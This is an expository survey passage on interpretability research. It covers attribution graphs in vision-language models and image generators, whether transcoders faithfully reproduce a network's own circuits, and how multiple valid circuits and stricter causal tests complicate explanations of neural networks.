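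Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, traced circuits in Gemma-3-4B, a language model that receives images from a separate vision encoder. Their clearest case for looking beyond a saliency map is one in which the model was shown a hand with six fingers, asked how many there were, and answered five. A map that highlighted the hand would not show whether the model had miscounted the fingers or had recognised a hand and assumed the usual number. In the attribution graph, a visual feature for hands led to features for the number five and from there to the answer. Yang and colleagues found no feature for six, although the model does have features that respond to groups of three objects. This favours the second explanation. However, their graphs start from the vision encoder's output, and they think the encoder may have failed to pass on the sixth finger.

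In another graph, for a photograph of Mars, features for planets activated features for rockets and space shuttles. No map of the photograph could show this, because the photograph contains no spacecraft to highlight.

Yang and colleagues tested the planet circuit by swapping features. With the photograph of Mars and the words "This is the planet" as input, they suppressed the visual features for Mars in the middle layers and switched on the features that a photograph of Earth had activated. Later features and the final output changed to ones about Earth. This result supports the path from the visual features to the name, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments on CLIP, because Yang and colleagues changed the replacement model instead of the original and judged the results by inspection. The swap also does not test the explanation of the six fingers.

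### Competing influences in an image generator

FLUX.1[schnell] turns random noise into an image in four steps, guided by a text prompt. Mazur and colleagues trained transcoders for 16 of its layers, with separate ones for text and image representations. Each attribution graph explains one feature's activity at one step, rather than the whole image.

The prompt "a white stop sign" often produces a red one. In the graph of a feature for red areas, features associated with stop signs had positive edges and features for the word "white" had negative ones, and the positive edges outweighed the negative. A signed gradient map over the words of the prompt might also show that "stop sign" pushes towards red. The graph also shows the internal features through which this happens, which can be changed.

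Mazur and colleagues did this for eight prompts with unusual colours, using 30 random starts for each. They always suppressed the feature for red, either alone or with three others, and varied how they chose the three. A person then judged the pictures without knowing which method had produced each one.

| How they chose the three other features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
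| No features suppressed | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Only the red feature suppressed | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Most active on the prompt's words | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Most active compared with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Most often active together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| From the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

This is an unusually fair test of whether the connections add anything, because the alternatives use the same features and ignore only the edges between them. The graph's advantage was modest. It destroyed fewer objects than the next-best method, but its lead in producing the requested colour was not statistically significant. It failed completely on a blue strawberry, where removing the associations with red also removed the strawberry.

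Negative edges led to a less obvious finding. One feature that was active on the word "dog" had many negative edges, including edges to features for cats. Mazur and colleagues guessed that it kept cats out of pictures of dogs, and tried four changes on 36 pictures each:

- Suppressing the cat features in pictures of cats removed the cat in 32 cases.
- Suppressing the dog features in pictures of dogs removed the dog in 29 cases, but a cat appeared in only one.
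- Reversing the effect of the suspected feature alone never produced a cat.
- Weakening the dog features and reversing the suspected feature together produced a cat in 13 cases.

A score for how much each feature contributes to a picture of a dog would not identify which animal a feature keeps out of the picture. The result is consistent with the graph, but it does not isolate the suspected feature's effect because the joint change used different strengths from the separate changes.

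In the graphs, text's share of the influence also fell over the four steps, from 89.9% at the first to 5.4% at the last. If that is right, changing text features should affect the picture only in the early steps. Suppressing the text features for "cat" during the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of pictures, and suppressing them during the last two removed it from none.

In these experiments, only the layers containing the altered features ran on transcoders. The rest of the original network ran unchanged, including the many later layers that the graphs do not cover, so the effects were tested in something close to the real generator. However, Mazur and colleagues found the examples by building about 150 graphs and following up those that suggested a testable idea, so the examples are not a random sample.

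In one comparison, they tested the edge scores. A feature for reflections in water had one dominant source, a similar feature one layer earlier. Suppressing that source removed or noticeably weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 pictures, and the water stayed intact in 38 of those. Suppressing the later feature removed or noticeably weakened the reflection in 48 pictures, but the water stayed intact in only 18 of those. Suppressing two other features from the earlier layer, whose edges were about 1% as strong as the dominant one, changed none of the 85 pictures.

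## Whether an internal graph shows the network's own circuit

In most attribution graphs, the nodes are transcoder features, so the graph describes a replacement for the network. Olah warns that a transcoder can predict a layer's outputs accurately without using the layer's own mechanism. A transcoder learns only from a layer's inputs and outputs, so the argument about saliency maps also applies to a single layer.

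### Two layers with the same training data

Suppose Networks A and B are each one layer of a larger network, and the layer before them outputs only non-negative values, as a ReLU layer does. Both then output |x1 − x2|. If a transcoder is trained on each layer's outputs for the same inputs, the two transcoders have identical training data. With the same random seed, the transcoders are identical too, so at least one of them takes different steps from the layer it replaces.

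The sparsity penalty affects which steps the transcoder learns. Network A has one active unit at both (3, 1) and (1, 3), whereas Network B has three at (3, 1) and two at (1, 3). A penalty on the number of active features therefore favours Network A's solution, even if the data came from Network B. The attribution graph for (3, 1) would then show a single feature contributing 2 to the output, although Network B adds 4, −3 and 1. The error nodes would not reveal this mismatch, because the transcoder predicts the output exactly and they would be zero.

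### A feature that the original layer lacks

Transcoders can also go wrong because their training data cover only some inputs. Olah demonstrated this in August 2025 with a toy model, in a note that he described as very preliminary. The original layer takes the absolute value of each input separately:

y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

Each input value in the training data was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. On this data, a transcoder with a sparsity penalty learned almost exactly the layer's own pairs of units.

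Olah then made one particular input, p, turn up in 5% of the training examples. It has a 1 in each of the first three positions and zeros everywhere else. The original layer needs three active units to handle p. The transcoder found a cheaper solution, a single feature that recognises p and produces all three outputs at once:

contribution to y = p · ReLU(λ · (p·x) − b)

For example, let λ = 1 and b = 2. At p, the dot product p·x is 3, so the ReLU gives 1 and the feature adds 1 to each of the first three outputs, which is correct. For most other inputs, the first three values add up to less than 2 and the feature stays off. Olah calls this a datapoint feature. The original layer has no such feature and processes p like any other input. A graph for p would suggest that the layer had memorised a pattern, when it only computes three unrelated absolute values.

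Datapoint features need both a repeated example and a sparsity penalty. When Olah varied the two, their product determined whether a feature formed.

Gradients can expose this mistake. A layer with several outputs has a matrix of gradients, called the Jacobian, with one row for each output and one column for each input. If x1 rises from 1 to 1.1 at p, the first three outputs of the original layer become (1.1, 1, 1), while those of the datapoint feature become (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the two Jacobians:

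‖J_layer − J_transcoder‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between their entries. Calculating both matrices in full would take a lot of computation, so he multiplied each by random vectors and compared the results, which gives the same penalty on average. The datapoint feature disappeared, but the features for the three separate inputs remained slightly distorted.

Jacobian matching works here because the layer and the transcoder agree at p but compute different functions around it. Networks A and C differ in the same way. But networks A and B compute the same function around p, so the penalty is zero whichever of them the transcoder copies.

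Olah argues that the Jacobian is a natural standard form of a ReLU layer's weights. It sums the product of each active unit's outgoing and incoming weights, so it does not depend on how the units are ordered or scaled. It also does not depend on how the sum is divided among the units, which is where Networks A and B differ. Jacobians at many inputs can determine the weights of an identifiable layer if its architecture is known. A transcoder usually has far more units than the layer it replaces, so it doesn't meet that condition.

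Olah mentions two other problems. A transcoder can satisfy the penalty with features that have steep slopes but very negative biases, so they are barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable. If a network spreads one feature over ten units that also help represent other things, the Jacobian includes traces of those things, which a clean description should leave out.

### How well real transcoders match their layers

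Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that for a layer of the language model Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the layer's own was only about 0.3. Features that each copied a single hidden unit of the layer were enough to match the Jacobian as well as the whole transcoder did, and the remaining features reached a similarity of about 0.05.

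They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random seed. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other transcoder, and these accounted for 14% of all feature activity. About half of the matched features were copies of single units. Most of the nodes in a graph built from such a transcoder could therefore change if someone retrained it.

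The low Jacobian score is not conclusive, because Olah gave a reason to expect an imperfect match and Shabalin and Piotrowski did not test the effects of larger changes. The dependence on the seed is stronger evidence that the graph does not show the network's own circuit, because the layer stays the same when the seed changes.

Transcoders do learn something about a layer's actual components. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a network whose MLP layers add up known vectors, so learned features could be compared with them directly. The closest transcoder features had an average cosine similarity to those vectors 53% higher than the closest sparse-autoencoder features did. The autoencoder used only the layer's outputs, while the transcoder also used its inputs.

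### Two steps turned into one

Cross-layer transcoders have more room for error because their features can contribute to later layers directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this on a hand-built network with two layers. Its four inputs, a, b, c and d, are each 1 or −1, and its output is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d:

First layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

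Second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1, f and h are 0, and i is 1. If c and d are equal, then g and h are both 0, and i is at most ReLU(1 − 1) = 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly using eight first-layer features and no second-layer features. The eight features acted like a lookup table. Four each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is 1 and wrote the values of both layers directly. The other four detected pairs of equal inputs and cancelled the values that should be zero. A graph made from this transcoder would run straight from the inputs to the answer, although the real network needs the intermediate values e, f, g and h.

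The penalty encourages this shortcut because it rises less when an active feature writes to more layers than when more features become active. In a common version, the penalty grows with the length of the vector formed by concatenating the feature's decoder vectors. If those vectors are equally long, a feature that writes to four layers has twice the penalty of one that writes to a single layer, while four separate features have four times the penalty.

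The lookup table must fail on some inputs other than the 16. The second-layer unit's boundary bends where first-layer units switch on or off, and a single layer of features that read only a, b, c and d cannot reproduce such a bend. As with Networks A and C, testing a wider range of inputs could reveal this error.

The evidence from real language models is indirect, because nobody knows their true circuits. In GPT-2 Small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders, whose features contribute only to the output of their own layer, had similar numbers of active features in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, cross-layer graphs for several dozen prompts attributed almost all of the support for the top answer to the first two layers, while in the per-layer graphs support built up steadily with depth.

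The shortcut would produce these patterns, but they could also have a harmless cause. Cross-layer transcoders are designed partly to represent a feature once, at an early layer, when many later layers repeat it. The two kinds of transcoder for Gemma also came from different sources.

In one example, Gemma completes a list of verbs in a standard software licence with the word "sell". The per-layer graph included a feature for lists of present-tense verbs. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart, so it looked as if the model had memorised the text. The verb feature was active for 11 of 20 unrelated lists of verbs and for none of 20 other prompts. Steering against it changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This is fairly good evidence that the cross-layer graph left out a general feature that influences the answer.

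### Limits on how far a transcoder can stray

Per-layer transcoders avoided the shortcut in the toy network. Their second-layer feature read only e, f, g and h, and was active only when the answer was 1. Olah gives a general reason to expect them to do better. Each transcoder has to predict the real output of its layer in a single nonlinear step, so the replacement cannot diverge far from the network before the next comparison. Similarly, two sorting programs whose memory had to match after every step would probably be the same program.

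This is a strong argument against the idea that a per-layer graph might be wrong throughout. But a transcoder could still fail to distinguish Networks A and B, because their difference fits inside one layer.

Interventions can expose both kinds of error if they change the right part of the network. Deleting the second-layer unit in the Boolean network removes the answer, which a graph without second-layer features cannot explain. Deleting Network B's unit ReLU(x1) at (3, 1) raises the output from 2 to 5, and Network A has no unit whose deletion would do that. But changing the layer's inputs, or changing its output and watching later layers, cannot distinguish A from B. Experiments that alter one transcoder feature and observe later ones, including many on vision models and image generators, can therefore confirm the connections between layers while missing a mistake inside a layer.

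### Several circuits in one network

Building the graph from the network's own units avoids the problem with transcoders, since anyone who has the weights can see whether a layer is Network A or Network B. But a list of billions of weights explains very little, so researchers look for a small part of the network that accounts for a behaviour, and there may be more than one such part.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two hidden units each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1. If either copy is deleted, the other still produces the right output for both input values. The first copy alone, the second copy alone and the two together are therefore all perfect circuits by the usual standard. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the pair but still leaves two circuits of equal size.

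Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such alternatives exhaustively. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. For each one, they looked for ways to label its units as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the units' values. The subnetworks had an average of 535.8 such labellings each, or about 45,500 in total.

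They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for units that might carry it out. To test a candidate placement, they ran the network on two inputs, copied the values of the relevant units from one run into the other, and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, but both passed, in a total of 159 placements.

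Larger networks had more alternatives. When the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and that of placements from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic tasks reduced these numbers but did not remove the ambiguity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

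There are so many circuits partly because two count as different if one has a single connection that the other lacks, even if that connection does nothing useful. The circuits also only had to perform a simple task with the rest of the network deleted. But double counting cannot explain the success of two algorithms with different intermediate results, because both also passed a test that changed values inside the network.

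### Whether the alternatives are interchangeable

Exhaustive searches are impossible in language models, but researchers can run a search repeatedly and compare the results. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, did this with five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When a sequence appeared a second time in the prompt, the models had to copy the word that had followed it the first time. The researchers used five sets of words, four from different frequency ranges and one mixing all four ranges. They ran three searches per model on each set, giving 75 circuits. Each search removed connections between attention heads and MLP layers if this hardly changed the output.

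In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied the analyst's decisions while keeping the model, GPT-2 Small, and the task, completing a sentence with the right name, fixed. Mahale tested combinations of seven choices, including how to rank connections, how to remove them and how to score the result. Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit.

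| | Pythia circuits | GPT-2 circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap in connections | 37% to 76% on average between frequency ranges, depending on the model | 4% for the median pair |
| Accuracy of the circuits | 88% to 96% in models above 70 million parameters | 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size |
| Pairs agree on whether an example is answered correctly | 78% to 93% of examples in the same models | 60% of examples |
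| Agreement expected if errors were unrelated | Roughly 79% to 92% | Roughly 60% |

The two studies reach opposite conclusions. Bayat Makou and colleagues regard their circuits as different samples of one mechanism. Mahale argues that the GPT-2 circuits are not interchangeable, because Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.015.

The last two rows of the table show why agreement alone cannot establish that a graph shows the network's own circuit. Two circuits that are each right on 90% of examples will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated, because both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. The Pythia circuits agree about as often as expected from their accuracy, and so do the GPT-2 circuits.

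The better evidence from Pythia comes from testing circuits on one another's inputs. Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy in the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as in their own. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that those common to all five lacked. Searches within a single frequency range also found different connections. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches, but the circuits worked equally well on one another's data.

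The same test can detect a real difference between circuits. The researchers trained small transformers to follow two rules, one that copied from the prompt and one that used a memorised table. Connections specific to one rule did not help under the other.

They also exchanged internal values between prompts with rarer and more common words, and in the larger models the output followed the exchanged values at least 94% of the time. These exchanges are weaker evidence about the steps because they worked best in late layers, where the model may already have computed the answer. Each search kept or removed a connection at all positions in the prompt at once, so it could miss differences in the positions where the circuits use that connection. A separate check found that such differences were slightly larger between frequency ranges than between repeated searches. Still, given the transfer results,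 many differences between the Pythia circuits were probably by-products of the search.

Mahale's circuits varied in more important ways. About a third had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits were right on only about half the prompts, so it isn't surprising that these differ from circuits with 10,000 connections. Mahale also turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the model the behaviour arises and how many parts it involves, and the statements differed for 73% of pairs. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and the statements mentioned only early, middle or late layers, 27% of pairs still differed, so size does not explain all the variation.

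The results are compatible. Different circuits may be equally good samples of the same mechanism when they come from one search method with settings chosen to preserve accuracy. If the settings vary widely, some circuits will miss much of the behaviour, and analysts may attribute the behaviour to different parts of the model. Mahale did not run transfer tests, so it is unclear how many of the more accurate GPT-2 circuits would also have been interchangeable.

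Other work suggests that both the model and the method can cause circuits to vary. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing examples with equivalent ones can change a circuit substantially. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high. The study also compared two standard ways of removing the same units, setting them to zero and giving them values from other inputs, and found that the two methods disagreed completely about those units.

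### What counts as the same circuit

These studies use different standards for deciding whether two circuits are the same. Applying four possible standards to the small networks from earlier sections shows how much the choice matters. Split A is Network A with its first unit divided into two copies that share the outgoing weight.

| Standard | Split A compared with A | Network B compared with A | Network C compared with A |
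|---|---|---|---|
| Connections | Different | Different | Different |
| Outputs for inputs of zero and one | Same | Same | Same |
| Outputs for all non-negative inputs | Same | Same | Different |
| Quantities held by hidden units, ignoring copies | Same | Different | Different |

Méloux and colleagues' 85 circuits differ in their connections. The labels for the units come closer to the last standard, because they describe what each unit represents. Bayat Makou and colleagues use connections to show that circuits differ, and use accuracy to argue that they are interchangeable. Mahale compares connections, the examples each circuit gets right, and the statements derived from the circuits.

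People who want to know how a network works usually care about the last row. Comparing connections counts too many mechanisms, since it treats Network A and Split A as different. Comparing outputs misses the real differences between Networks A and B.

Describing circuits in terms of large parts can also hide differences between them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits for different tasks overlapped heavily when the parts were attention heads and whole MLP layers, because the circuits contained largely the same MLP layers. Bayat Makou and colleagues found a related problem with how researchers often test circuits, which is to keep every outgoing connection of the selected parts instead of only the selected connections. This raised the accuracy of their common core by 22 to 85 percentage points, so an incomplete circuit can look nearly complete.

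### Using the network's own units

Some researchers reply that a network's units are not an arbitrary choice of parts. A ReLU acts on each unit separately, so mixing the values that enter several ReLUs generally changes the function. Researchers call such units a privileged basis. Srinivas objects that this argument relies on accidental structure.

Shabalin and Piotrowski's results give some support for using units. They found that the most stable transcoder features tended to copy units. They also built a replacement for Gemma 3 4B from the most active units and a trained linear correction. Its predictions were closer to the original model's than those of a transcoder replacement. But single units were poor at representing specific things. When the researchers looked for a detector for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 76% of the time,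 while the best unit almost never did.

Using real units would not solve the problem that Méloux and colleagues found, because their circuits already consisted of real units. The question was which units to include and what those units represent.

### Stricter causal tests

The network with two copies of X shows how a stricter test can help. Suppose X is 0 and someone sets the first copy to 1. The network outputs 1, but a circuit that contains only the second copy predicts 0. A circuit that contains only the first copy fails in the same way when someone changes the second. Only the circuit with both copies predicts every result. The original test produced a tie because it checked whether a part was enough to produce the behaviour, and either copy is enough.

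In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to a language model with 67 million parameters. They divide its weight matrices into simple components that add up to the original weights, so the decomposition, unlike a transcoder, cannot replace Network B's weights with Network A's. For each input, a second network estimates which components are necessary. Removing any combination of the others, completely or partly, should then leave the language model's output unchanged.

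Removing the unnecessary components individually as well as together is a stricter test than only removing them together. At the input (3, 1), the cancelling pair added to Network A contributes 20 and −20 to an output of 2. Removing both units leaves the output at 2, so a test that only removes them together would leave the pair out of the circuit. Removing one changes the output to 22 or −18, so the stricter test keeps both. The resulting circuit is larger, but it correctly predicts what happens when only one of the two units changes.

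Bushnaq and colleagues trained the decomposition against combinations of components chosen to do the most damage. On average, it needed 205 of about 10,000 active components at each position in the text. It withstood a short search for harmful combinations fairly well, but a 160-step search found combinations that changed the output drastically. They do not think a good decomposition must withstand every such attack, but the result shows that components that look unnecessary in ordinary tests can matter in combination.

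### Explanations that only need to work

Having several explanations may also be acceptable. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it predicts what a network will do or helps people control it. They compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

On this view, whether a layer is Network A or B matters only if an input is negative or someone edits its units. At (−1, 0), for example, Network A outputs 1 and Network B outputs 0. Someone who believed the layer was Network A might delete its comparing unit to make the output 0 whenever x1 is larger. At (3, 1), this would work in Network A, but Network B would output −2. The more kinds of prediction and control someone wants from an explanation, the more closely it has to follow the network's actual steps.

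Some uses also require people to agree on one explanation. Mahale's example is the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Such a document has little value if a second analyst using the same tool on the same system would locate the behaviour in different layers.

### Compared with input gradients

Ambiguity about a network's circuit is harder to resolve with input gradients than with internal evidence. Gradients at positive inputs never distinguish Networks A and B, but examining their hidden values once does. A transcoder loses this advantage because it learns only from a layer's inputs and outputs, but researchers can recover it by checking the transcoder's features against the layer's real units.

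Examining a network's internals can still leave several candidate circuits. A large model has too many combinations of parts to test them all, and if it has redundant routes, researchers can easily mistake one sufficient part for the whole mechanism. Better interventions can rule out some candidates, as they did for the network with two copies.

Even after every possible intervention, researchers would still have to choose how much detail to include in the graph. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simpler causal model that gives approximately the same outputs as the circuit, and points out that every circuit has several, depending on the level of abstraction. Network A can be described as two ReLU units, or as a subtraction followed by taking the absolute value. Both descriptions are accurate, so an experiment on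 Network A would give no reason to choose one over the other.
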